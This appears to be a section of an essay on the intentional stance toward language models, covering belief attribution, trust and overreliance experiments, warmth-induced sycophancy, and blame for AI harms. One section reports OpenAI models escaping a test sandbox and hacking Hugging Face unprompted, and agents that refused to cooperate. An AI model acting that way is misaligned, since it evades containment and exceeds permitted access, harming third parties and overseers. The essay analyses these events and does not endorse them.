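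Mental imagery is a deep concept. By some estimates, about 4% of people report little or no mental imagery, yet many of them accurately solve puzzles that others solve by mentally rotating an object. Psychologists conclude that these people manage without imagery, not that they have an unusual kind of it. Belief seems shallower. If a friend never eats meat and campaigns against animal farming, people say, without examining her brain, that she believes eating meat is wrong.

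By this standard, a model could have beliefs if its behaviour showed a suitable stable pattern, but it probably could not feel pain or nausea, which depend on particular bodily and neural processes. This distinction helps us judge what chatbots say about themselves. A user of the companion app Replika published a conversation in which the chatbot claimed to have tactile sensations. Shevlin would reject that claim, but he might accept a chatbot's statement that it believes a meeting is on Tuesday. He suggests that developers could reasonably let models attribute beliefs to themselves, but not emotions or bodily sensations.

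A realist like Fodor would deny that belief is shallow. He also held that the inner representations behind belief must have parts the thinker can recombine, so anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. Researchers are still investigating whether language models meet this kind of condition. Some other accounts of belief include features of human psychology that models are unlikely to share, such as discomfort at contrary evidence.

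Shevlin answers that it depends on what one wants to classify. For example, vertebrates and insects detect light with different kinds of cells. A biologist studying vertebrate vision would treat the vertebrate cell type as essential, but a biologist studying vision across the animal kingdom would not. Similarly, there may be a broader category that includes both human beliefs and the states that lead people to attribute beliefs to models. He accepts that the search for such a category could fail.

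The category could also be too broad to be useful if it included Dennett's chess computer. Shevlin points out that a chess computer's "beliefs" concern only the game, while a language model's cover almost any subject, and it can combine them to reach new conclusions. But much of what a model picks up from a user lasts only for that conversation. He therefore suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, including how much a state responds to evidence and how freely it combines with others. Human beliefs vary in these ways too. People with Capgras delusion, for example, insist that an impostor has replaced a relative, but fail to work out what else would have to be true if this were so.

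This view is hard to refute, partly because it does not specify how much of each feature a belief requires. It is useful because it replaces one unanswerable question with several that users can investigate. For example, Nadia can check whether her chatbot changes its answer when she shows it an invoice, and whether it gives the same answer next week.

### Do ordinary users have an alternative?

Dennett's chess player took the intentional stance because the other two stances were impractical. Most people who use AI systems are in a similar position, because they have not seen the training data and could not interpret the network's numbers. Some researchers conclude that the intentional stance is the only workable strategy for non-experts, who can use it without settling whether a machine really has intentions. They add the ethical condition that people should know before the interaction begins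 that they are dealing with a machine.

*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a 2024 online essay, applies this reasoning to language models. Attributing desires to a hammer teaches us nothing new about it, because its purpose explains all that a user needs to know. But thinking about graphics cards and network layers hardly helps anyone write a good prompt, while treating the model as a conversation partner does. Even the developers have no list of instructions to consult, because they trained the model to find its own solutions.

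A commenter on the essay pointed out that people who say a thermostat "wants" to keep a room warm do not expect it to make long-term plans. They use the same verb for human beings but expect different things of them. People will likewise develop a version of the intentional stance specific to language models. As that version works better, more of its success may come from what people have learned about models, and less from the assumption that a model is a rational agent.

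The claim that users have no alternative also seems too strong. People use the design stance on alarm clocks without understanding the mechanism, and someone who knows nothing about neural networks can likewise learn a rule such as checking every reference a chatbot gives. She could not manage a long conversation with such rules alone, but she can use the intentional stance for most of it and still remember the rules.

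### One question in two wordings

Suppose Nadia gives her chatbot a client's contract with an awkwardly written clause that requires thirty days' notice of cancellation. She asks, "Does this contract let my client cancel without notice?" In a separate conversation with the same model, she asks, "This contract lets my client cancel without notice, doesn't it?" The correct answer to both questions is no.

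| Stance | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | No usable prediction, because she would have to trace the electrical activity of the computers that run the model | No usable prediction, for the same reason |
| Design | Probably no, because developers trained it to give answers that fit the document | Yes is more likely than before, because training on human ratings can reward agreement |
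| Intentional | No, because it has read the clause and wants to help her | No, because it has still read the clause, and helping her means correcting her |

If the model answered "no" 95% of the time to the neutral question and 60% of the time to the leading one, the intentional stance would predict its answers well in the first case but be wrong 40% of the time in the second. (These figures are invented, and a strong current model would probably get such a simple question right in either form.) If Nadia generated two independent answers to the same question, they would disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "no". This comes to 9.5% for the neutral wording and 48% for the leading one, whereas a helpful person who had read the clause would not contradict herself nearly half the time.

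Nadia could keep the intentional stance by also attributing to the model a desire to please her. This would be an improvement, because it predicts the shift toward "yes" and gives her a reason not to reveal which answer she hopes for. But a desire to please doesn't explain why a model's answer would change when the new phrasing gives no hint of what the user wants. Ibrahim and Cheng mention, for example, that models can be sensitive to punctuation and to differences of dialect.

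The design stance does somewhat better here. It would lead Nadia to expect that details of the text may affect the answer, but she wouldn't know which ones. She would have to experiment, for instance by asking in three or four wordings, and read the clause herself if the answers differed.

The intentional stance also fails when a model describes itself. Anthropic once had an instance of its assistant Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small vending business in its offices. Shevlin recounts that Claudius claimed to have visited an address in person and said it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anyone who took this as a sincere statement of intention would have wrongly expected someone to arrive. Such reports, like other human-like cues, can come from the training text whether or not they are true.

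Another failure concerns rare tasks. A person who can carry out a procedure on familiar material can usually be expected to apply it to unfamiliar material too. Expecting the same of a model may overestimate it, because research cited by Ibrahim and Cheng found that a model's performance depends partly on how common a task or an answer is in its training text.

Another reader of *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* called the places where the stance stops working "shocking gaps". Models have improved a great deal since then, and their errors may be rarer but not necessarily easier to predict. Users who have seen hundreds of sensible answers also have less reason to look for errors.

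### The dispute over "rogue" models

*The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated environment during internal testing and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any employee directing them. After the news emerged in July 2026, people soon disagreed about whether to describe the event in terms of what the models were trying to do.

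Many accounts freely treated the models as agents. Perrigo wrote of a "rogue AI". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went further in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026), which describes three secret "AI civilizations" and calls their activity a conspiracy. The Associated Press headline *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) also made the models sound like the culprits.

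Critics thought that this language hid the company's part in the event. The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio used the phrase "the system from nowhere" to describe talk that ignores the human design of AI systems and treats them as a force that emerged by itself (*The System From Nowhere*, Salvaggio, 2026). Two weeks later, in *Models Don't Go Rogue* (2026), Salvaggio rejected the word "rogue" outright. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026), an essay written with Nobel Suhendra, also rejects the word but grants that the systems pose risks. The argument was still going in December, when Salvaggio reviewed "the year of rogue AI that wasn't" in *Things I Read About AI in 2026*.

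In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, the blogger Sean Goedecke (2026) argues that describing models in terms of aims predicts their behaviour better. He describes a group of agents that divided into planners and executors. Some worked on tasks that benefited only the group, some accepted being sacrificed for it, and others argued or refused to cooperate. These behaviours are unsurprising if one thinks of models as broadly human-like, but each needs a new explanation if one thinks of them as ordinary programs. Goedecke does not claim that the agents were conscious, just as people who say that Amazon "wants" something do not claim that the company has feelings.

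This is a good reason to use the intentional stance, but weaker evidence that it predicts well. People cooperate, betray one another, obey and rebel, so "they behaved like people" would have fitted many other outcomes too. Goedecke suggests that a 2009 essay arguably anticipated coordinated, self-sacrificing AI agents. But the role-play view also led Shanahan and colleagues to warn in 2023 that models with access to tools could do real harm while merely playing a part. They noted that stories about AI systems turning on people are common in the training text. Their main concern was characters that try to preserve themselves, so their warning fits the 2026 events only loosely. A fairer comparison would require each side to write down its predictions before the next incident.

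The two sides are also arguing about different things. "Rogue" implies that a model has turned against those it should obey. The intentional stance doesn't require this, since one can say that a model was trying to finish its task without suggesting that it rebelled. Patel himself combines the intentional stance with the design stance. He writes that OpenAI was training a model to be highly persistent, and sometimes set tasks that needed internet access OpenAI had forgotten to provide. That explains, from the design stance, where the aim came from. The intentional stance then helps to predict that a persistent system will look for another route when one is closed.

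Engineers who want to prevent a repeat can use both stances. From the design stance, they would change the training and stop setting impossible tasks. From the intentional stance, they would ask which other routes out of the test environment a determined agent might find, and close those too. Neither stance settles who is to blame, but the two sides disagree about this less than their language suggests. According to Goedecke, *Models Don't Go Rogue* ends by blaming OpenAI for inadequate safeguards. Goedecke agrees that the company is responsible, as it would be if a group of its interns had carried out the hack.

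## Does treating a model as an agent make people trust it too much?

Nadia sent a letter without checking it because she had read in a chatbot's reply that the dates were correct. Many writers fear that such cases will be common, because people who treat a model as an agent may trust it as they would a competent colleague and then act on its mistakes. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 works on the ethics of humanlike chatbots. Most focus on risks, including this kind of misplaced trust, but few link their recommendations to experimental results.

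Some evidence supports the fear. In several experiments, people trusted self-driving vehicles more when they had humanlike features, such as a name or a voice, that don't improve the driving. A 2025 meta-analysis described by Ferrario and colleagues found that humanlike cues in text chatbots have a small positive effect on users' responses. But it combined trust with liking, rapport and behaviour, and a person can like a chatbot without believing what it says.

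### Trust, reliance and calibration

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by arguing that people can be betrayed by those they trust but only disappointed by those they merely rely on. Her example was Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been late, but he would not have betrayed them.

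Baier holds that trusting somebody means depending on their goodwill, so trusting a model in this sense requires treating it as an agent that cares about the user. If Nadia later found a wrong date and felt let down by the chatbot, not just annoyed about the letter, she had trusted it rather than only relied on it.

Psychologists who study automation use "trust" more broadly. In an influential 2004 review, John Lee and Katrina See defined it as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. They counted machines as agents, so a pilot can trust an autopilot in this sense without thinking it wishes her well. Reliance is behavior, and it can differ from trust. A busy pilot may use an autopilot she distrusts, and a chatbot user may doubt an answer but use it because checking would take too long.

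Lee and See called trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They also considered how closely trust follows differences in ability. A user's trust has poor resolution if she trusts a program that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Her trust has low specificity if she trusts a chatbot equally on recipes and tax law, although it is much better at one.

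Researchers often use a simpler test. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect recommendations, and measures it by planting false information in a model's replies. These errors are easy to count, but the test treats each answer separately. Someone who accepts every answer from an adviser that is right 99% of the time will eventually accept a wrong one, but her reliance on it may still be sensible. Whether she trusts it too much also depends on how often she would be right without it.

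### The country experiment

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) tested whether people who attribute more of a mind to a model take more of its advice. In the summer of 2024, they asked 410 US adults 40 questions each about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw advice they believed came from ChatGPT and could change their answer. The advice actually came from people who had answered the same questions in an earlier study, which let the researchers control its accuracy.

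Participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 for consciousness and for 20 other mental capacities, about half of them before the questions and half afterwards. The ratings for the 20 capacities fell into the usual two groups, averaging 59 for intelligence (including knowing, planning and reasoning) and 12 for experience (including happiness and fear). Consciousness averaged 22, and 43% of participants gave it the lowest possible rating.

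The more intelligence people attributed to ChatGPT, the more often they took its advice when it disagreed with them. People who rated its intelligence 10 points higher switched to its answer in about three more of every hundred disagreements. People who attributed more experience to it, such as consciousness, took its advice slightly less often. The correlation for consciousness was r = −0.10, so these ratings accounted for only about 1% of the variation in advice-taking. A Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence against a positive relationship, since the data were roughly 50 times more probable if there was no relationship than if there was a positive one. It did not settle whether there was a weak negative relationship or none.

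These results weaken the claim that attributing any mental capacity to a model leads people to rely on it too much. The participants most inclined to think ChatGPT was conscious did not follow it more. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional system to be volatile or biased, and therefore a worse source of facts.

The results are less reassuring about the intentional stance. Dennett's procedure attributes beliefs and rational choice, which are much closer to the capacities on the intelligence scale than to happiness or fear. People who attributed the intelligence capacities to ChatGPT took more of its advice. However, a participant who rated ChatGPT highly for "knowing" may only have meant that it usually gets facts right, and people would also follow a reference book more if they thought it was accurate.

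However, participants who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted its advice more in general (r = 0.25), and those who said they trusted it more tended to take its advice more (r = 0.41). If stated trust were the only connection between consciousness ratings and advice-taking, we would expect a correlation of about 0.25 × 0.41, or +0.10, but it was −0.10. Something else about the people who saw consciousness in ChatGPT must have made them less willing to take its advice.

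They may have meant something closer to Baier's kind of trust. A person can be confident that a friend means well and still doubt what the friend says about the population of Colombia. If so, a question about relationships or grief might produce a different result from a question about geography, as Colombatto and colleagues point out. A survey that asked only about trust would have suggested that attributing consciousness to a model makes people rely on it more.

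The experiment cannot show what caused any of these patterns, because the researchers measured people's views of ChatGPT but did not change them. People who used companion apps more often attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and took less of its advice, so some feature of those users might explain part of the negative relationship between the two. Few participants attributed much consciousness to ChatGPT, so patterns among those who did are harder to detect. The advice was also a single line on a screen, and an hour-long conversation with a chatbot may influence people more.

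Chen and colleagues' companion video, described earlier, changed people's views but didn't make them rely on a model more. This may be because even the link with intelligence isn't causal, or because the video changed people's views too little to affect their choices.

### What following the advice was worth

Participants in the country experiment changed their answer on 58.3% of disagreements. Whether that was too much trust depends on who was usually right.

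Each question had two possible answers, so a participant and the adviser could disagree only when exactly one of them was right. Let G be the share of questions on which only the adviser was right, and L the share on which only the participant was. Someone who always follows the advice gains G and loses L. The questions that both get right count equally toward both accuracies, so

G − L = (adviser's accuracy) − (participant's own accuracy).

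Participants were right 62.7% of the time before seeing the advice, and the advice was right 62.5% of the time, so always following it would have lowered their accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

Suppose a person switches to the adviser's answer in a fraction s of disagreements, but can't tell in which ones she should. Her accuracy changes by s × (G − L). The table applies this formula to the real adviser and to an imaginary one that is right 90% of the time, which is probably closer to a current model's accuracy on such questions.

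| How often the person switches when they disagree | Her final accuracy, adviser right 62.5% of the time | Her final accuracy, adviser right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 62.7% | 62.7% |
| 58.3% of the time | 62.6% | 78.6% |
| Always | 62.5% | 90.0% |

Switching to the adviser's answer in 58.3% of disagreements does no harm with the first adviser. Someone who did the same with the second, better adviser would be trusting it too little, and would be 11.4 points less accurate than if she had always deferred to it.

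Participants disagreed with the real adviser on 38.6% of questions, and it was right on about half of those. If they had switched to its answer only when it was right, their accuracy would have risen to about 82%. Instead, it rose to 63.1%, which was not a statistically significant increase. If we treat the averages as if they came from one person, participants switched on about 60% of disagreements when the advice was right and 57% when it was wrong.

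Participants were equally poor at judging the adviser as a whole. Those who happened to receive better advice did not take noticeably more of it, and on average participants did not take less advice in the second half of the task. Neither result is surprising, because the program never revealed the correct answers.

### Learning whether an adviser is any good

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied what happens when people do find out. Students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the correct answer in some groups and always for the wrong answer in others.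 In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

The table shows the share of students who adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation. The first two rows come from separate experiments in which the student was unsure about the last question. The other two rows come from a larger experiment in which the student already had the right answer and was very sure of it.

| Last question | Did students learn the correct answers along the way? | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
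|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student sure and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student sure and right | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the correct answers relied much less on a model that had always been wrong. Among students who didn't learn them, the model's record made no reliable difference to how much they relied on it (the gap in the last row could easily be chance). Reliance was generally high from the first conversation and fell only when students had proof of mistakes. Most people ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, so they seldom get proof that it was wrong.

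The 61% is also a case of reliance without trust. Students who had watched the model fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, but most of them still took its side on a question they were unsure about. Some would have switched by chance, since they were close to guessing, but Jones and colleagues estimated that share at only about 40%. If the students had only filled in a questionnaire about trust, they would have looked suitably cautious.

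It is less clear that any of this depended on treating the model as an agent. In the larger experiment, some students saw only a line stating which answer the LLM assistant considered correct, instead of having a conversation. On the last question, these hints persuaded 17% of students, compared with 42% for conversations. But conversations also contain reasons, and a false argument about physics can persuade someone who feels no inclination to treat the model as an agent. People can evidently learn whether to rely on a source without treating it as an agent, since students used the hints' track record much as they used that of the conversations. When they knew the correct answers, 25% followed a hint that had always been right before and 6% followed one that had always been wrong.

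The researchers looked for tactics associated with successful persuasion, and flattery stood out. When the model flattered the student in its first message, the odds of persuasion were about 2.5 times higher, even after accounting for how the student had opened the conversation. Flattery would mean little from something the student did not treat as a social partner, so this hints that the pull to treat the model as one has some effect. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, and GPT-5, which they used in their last experiment, was still very persuasive even though it flattered people far less than GPT-4.5 had in the earlier ones.

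### Human advisers and trust after errors

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues paired some members of the public with GPT-5 and others with a fellow participant. They gave the model and the human the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer, and described each only as "an advisor". Participants ended up agreeing with the model in 83% of conversations and with the human in 65%. If people relied on models because they saw them as agents, we might expect them to rely even more on real people.

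Of the people who talked to the model, 94% correctly identified it as an AI. About half of those with a human adviser also thought they were talking to an AI. On the last question, people in this second group sided with the human about half the time, whether they thought the adviser was a person or an AI. So in this setting, believing that the adviser was a person did not make people noticeably more willing to follow it. The model's advantage may have come from its arguments, which were longer and used mathematics much more often. However, everyone in this experiment had a conversation, so people may have taken the intentional stance toward both kinds of adviser.

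Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it would serve them better than a human. Human features seem to reduce this reaction. Colombatto and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Ewart de Visser and others, which found that when agents made errors, people lost trust more slowly in the more humanlike ones.

Jones's participants behaved somewhat similarly. A model that had been right in all four earlier conversations persuaded people on the last question 90% of the time, compared with 55% for a model that had been right in only two. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be chance. But people were sceptical of the human advisers from the start, so there was less trust to lose. The advisers may also have explained correct answers so badly that they got little credit for being right. Participants recognised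 the model as an AI and were still much less willing to accept its answers when it had made mistakes, so conversation alone does not seem to protect a model's reputation.

Whether losing trust slowly is a mistake depends on what the user already knew. Suppose Nadia thinks her chatbot is equally likely to get 90% of dates right or only 60%. She checks one date and finds it wrong. A 60% chatbot makes such errors four times as often as a 90% one (40% against 10%), so the probability that hers is the 90% one should fall from 50% to 20%. If the date had been right, the probability should have risen only to 60%. After the error, she would need four correct dates in a row before the 90% chatbot was more likely than the 60% one.

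With these numbers, calibrated trust falls much faster than it rises, and an apology that made Nadia feel the error was a one-off would mislead her. But if a long record had made her 99% sure that the chatbot was good, one wrong date should lower this only to about 96%, and a humanlike response that kept her from abandoning it would then help her.

### Friendly greetings and warm models

Some cues make a model seem more trustworthy without making it more reliable. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Rel-A.I*, tested one such cue, a friendly greeting. Fifty people played a trivia game with two AI agents, one of which began half its replies with a phrase such as "I'm happy to help!" Players saw only the beginning of each answer, such as "I'm certain it's…", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They gained points for relying on a correct answer and lost points for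 relying on a wrong one.

The greetings raised ratings of the agent's warmth by 33%, but ratings of its competence by only 8% and reliance by less than 2%. Players who thought the greeting made the agent more competent relied on it considerably more, and competence predicted reliance better than warmth or human-likeness did. As in the country experiment, reliance seems to depend most on whether people think the system is good at the job. Warmth may still affect reliance indirectly, since some people take it as a sign of competence.

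A warm model may also be less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) told a model to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing the content. They trained five language models on the rewritten replies and tested them on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. On average, the training raised the probability of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task.

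The damage was greatest where a user might most want a sympathetic listener:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after training for warmth |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11 points |

In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees.

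The warm models did about as well as the originals on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style, and those models made about as many errors as before or fewer. This suggests that the warmth, rather than retraining in general, caused the extra errors. Telling a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

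The study measured models, not people, so it does not show that anyone trusted the warm versions more. But users could be worse off even if they didn't. Suppose someone answers two-option questions and switches to her adviser's answer in 58.3% of disagreements, as in the country experiment. If the adviser becomes 7.4 points less accurate and she keeps switching at the same rate, her own accuracy falls by 0.583 × 7.4, or about 4.3 points. A user who takes friendliness as a mild sign of reliability would adjust her trust in the wrong direction.

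Developers can probably reduce this conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together during training, or using examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. They did not test either approach.

### "I'm not sure, but…"

Expressions of doubt are humanlike too, but they can make people more careful. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people to answer eight hard yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants could see answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong, and everyone could use any other source. For some, half of the AI's answers began with first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but…"), and for others, with impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but…").

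People who saw the AI express doubt in the first person agreed with it less often and got more questions right than those who saw no doubt. The researchers had added the doubt at random, to right and wrong answers alike. If people had simply rejected more of the doubtful answers, they would have rejected as many right ones as wrong ones, and their accuracy would have stayed the same. So they must have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An exploratory analysis supports this, tracing the gain to less reliance on wrong answers. Perhaps the doubt prompted people to look things up.

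Doubt expressed impersonally had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. The true effects could be the same size, so this does not establish that the first person works better. If it does, this may be partly because "I'm not sure" leads readers to imagine a speaker who has considered the question and found it hard. In that case, the intentional stance would be helping people avoid overreliance. By contrast, in Cohn's experiments, described earlier, using "I" without expressing doubt had no consistent effect on trust.

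Outside an experiment, this remedy works only as well as a model's stated doubt tracks its real error rate. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that the confidence and doubt language models expressed were poor guides to their accuracy. If a model hedges on easy questions and is confidently wrong on hard ones, a reader who takes its words as she would a careful colleague's will check the easy answers and accept the wrong ones. Wrong answers stated without a hedge can also mislead, since people rarely override plain statements, as Zhou and colleagues note.

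People also interpret a model's doubt according to how it usually talks. In another of Zhou's experiments, players relied less on a moderately confident phrase, such as "I believe it's…", when it came from an agent that was usually certain than from one that was usually unsure. People would probably treat two human colleagues the same way. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of guidance for designers, recommends first-person doubt among other patterns, but warns that remedies for overreliance can backfire and advises testing them with a product's users.

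Cues that have nothing to do with minds can also mislead people. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), experiments have found that explanations can increase reliance without improving decisions, and that citations can increase trust even when the cited sources give weak support. So even if a developer removed every humanlike feature from a chatbot, users could still trust it because of citations they haven't checked.

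### Trusting too little

Some of the same research suggests that people often reject advice they should take. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI adviser was right 75% of the time. Participants rejected its advice on 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those rejections were mistakes. They rejected 28% of its correct advice and 39% of its incorrect advice, so they were only slightly able to tell the two apart. If each decision was between two options, they would have been right about 64% of the time, compared with 75% if they had accepted all the advice.

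By the usual definition, these participants also overrelied on the AI, since they accepted 61% of its wrong advice. The same people can therefore show both undertrust and overreliance during the same task. Urging these participants to be more sceptical would probably have led them to reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, that could easily have made their results worse. More detailed advice did not help them distinguish good advice from bad.

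Attributing a mind to a model might also contribute to people trusting it too little. In the country experiment, people who attributed more feeling to ChatGPT took slightly less of its advice. If the adviser had been right 90% of the time, that extra caution would have led them to give fewer correct answers. Someone who thinks of a model as a mere text generator may also trust it too little, and dismiss a correct warning about a contract.

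Someone with calibrated trust in a model can still have good reason to check its work, even if it is nearly always right. Suppose Nadia needs three minutes to compare the dates in a letter with the invoices, and two hours to put things right if she sends a letter with a wrong date. Checking saves time on average whenever the chance of an error is above 3/120, or 2.5%. A chatbot that gets 95% of such letters right deserves a good deal of trust by ordinary standards, but Nadia should still check its dates because its 5% error rate is above that threshold.

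## Who is held responsible when a model is treated as an agent?

Suppose Nadia skips the three-minute check and sends a letter with a wrong payment date. Her client trusts the letter, pays a supplier late and owes a £400 penalty. He could blame Nadia, the chatbot, the company that runs it, or himself for not looking at his own invoice.

People use "responsible" in several senses. Causal responsibility concerns what brought the harm about. Both the chatbot's false assurance and Nadia's decision to send the letter helped cause the penalty. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. Someone who breaks a lamp during an epileptic seizure causes the damage but deserves no blame. Legal responsibility, or liability, concerns who has to pay compensation or face punishment. It can fall on people who did nothing wrong, such as an employer whose employee was careless.

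A chatbot can cause harm, but it cannot owe the victim money. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that an AI system is not a legal person in American law, so a victim has to trace the fault to a human being or a company. Moral responsibility is more disputed. People who treat a model as an agent may blame it as they would blame a person, and Freire and colleagues warn that companies could then evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent".

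### Blaming a machine for its choices

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American adults about a scenario in which an AI system hacked bank accounts. Versions of the scenario differed in who had decided what, and just over 50 people read each one. Participants rated the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, so they could blame one more without blaming the other less.

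| What happened in the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

The AI did the same hacking each time, but readers blamed it much more when it had chosen the method. An earlier group often mentioned intention, foresight or autonomy when explaining their ratings. So people seem to blame a machine partly because they think of it as choosing. However, these readers learned from the story that the AI had chosen, so the experiment does not show that they would have thought of it that way without being told.

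Readers still judged the machine more leniently than a person. In another version, an AI told a human to make money and the human decided to hack. Readers gave that human a blame rating of about 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same choice.

Carro and Lagnado then added the AI's developer to the story. In one version the developer had skipped security tests, and in another it had found the danger and released the system anyway. Readers held the developer highly responsible in both. They blamed the user less than before, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story affects only how people judge the other humans.

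However, when they described the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28. Adding a piece of software can evidently also make a person seem less guilty.

### Is blame taken from people or added?

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on whether blame for an AI replaces blame for people. In the first of its three studies, 180 people read scenarios based on real incidents, such as a photo app labelling pictures of African Americans as gorillas. They then divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average, the AI received 8%, the programmer 40% and the company 35%. People who attributed more of a mind to the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

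Because the shares had to total 100%, any extra blame for the AI had to reduce someone else's share, so this result may not be evidence of scapegoating. In the second study, Joo removed this constraint and asked for separate ratings from 1 ("not at all" at fault) to 7. Some participants read about a plain AI system, while others read about one with a name, an age and a hobby, details that led them to attribute more of a mind to it.

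The last two columns below convert the average ratings into shares, counting from the bottom of the scale.

| | Rating, plain AI | Rating, AI with a personality | Share, plain AI | Share, AI with a personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Programmers | 5.78 | 6.13 | 32.3% | 31.2% |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 31.3% | 30.7% |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 27.2% | 25.7% |

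Participants blamed the AI more when it had a personality. On average they also blamed everyone else slightly more, though those differences could easily be due to chance. The company's share of the total blame fell even though its rating rose, so a researcher who recorded only shares might conclude that participants blamed the company less.

Joo's third study returned to having participants divide 100% among the parties, and also told them what each party had done. Giving the AI a personality raised its share from 5.8% to 10.2% and lowered the company's from 29.5% to 23.2%. Both differences were barely significant in a one-tailed test, which detects a difference only in the predicted direction, and neither would have been significant in the more usual two-tailed test.

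Joo's results suggest that when people can assign as much blame as they like, as newspaper readers can, they mostly blame the AI without blaming others less. When they have a fixed amount to divide, as a jury does when it has to split one sum of damages, any blame they give the AI may reduce the company's share.

### "Dr. A.I. made an error"

Companies and journalists often make an AI system the subject of a sentence. Earlier research on accidents suggests that this could affect how much people blame it. People who read that a woman "toppled the candle" at a restaurant table blamed her more, and held her liable for more money, than people who read that "the candle toppled".

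Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested the same idea with a language model. They told 122 students about "Dr. A.I.", which had recommended a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several people went to hospital and one died. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" good advice and then "made an error". In the instrument version, the company had designed it to provide good advice, and the dangerous recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. Students rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, and said how much experience they had with AI.

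The main finding was that the effect of wording depended on students' experience with AI (z = 2.13, p = 0.032). Students with little experience held Dr. A.I. more responsible in the agent version than in the instrument version, while more experienced students did not. Petersen and Almor also report that students, including experienced ones, held the company less responsible in the agent version. They warn that such language could help companies avoid accountability.

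The averages give much less support for this warning:

| Average responsibility | Agent wording | Instrument wording |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The wording made almost no difference to the AI's average, and the company's average was higher with the agent wording, the opposite of the reported effect. Averages can mislead here because many students chose exactly 0, 50 or 100, so the researchers used a statistical model suited to such data. Because that model included an interaction between wording and experience, its figure for wording normally describes students at one level of experience, not the whole group, which may explain the mismatch. The study is weak evidence that calling an AI model an agent protects its maker.

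Experience was more strongly related to blame than wording was. The quarter of students with the least experience gave the AI an average blame rating of 60, compared with 34 from the quarter with the most. Scores on a general questionnaire about anthropomorphism did not help predict the ratings.

An earlier study found that wording can also shift responsibility from one person to another. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with a machine-learning program, for $432,500. Christie's said in its publicity that an artificial intelligence had created the picture. All the money went to Obvious, the group of artists who had selected and printed it, and none to Robbie Barrat, the programmer whose code they had apparently adapted.

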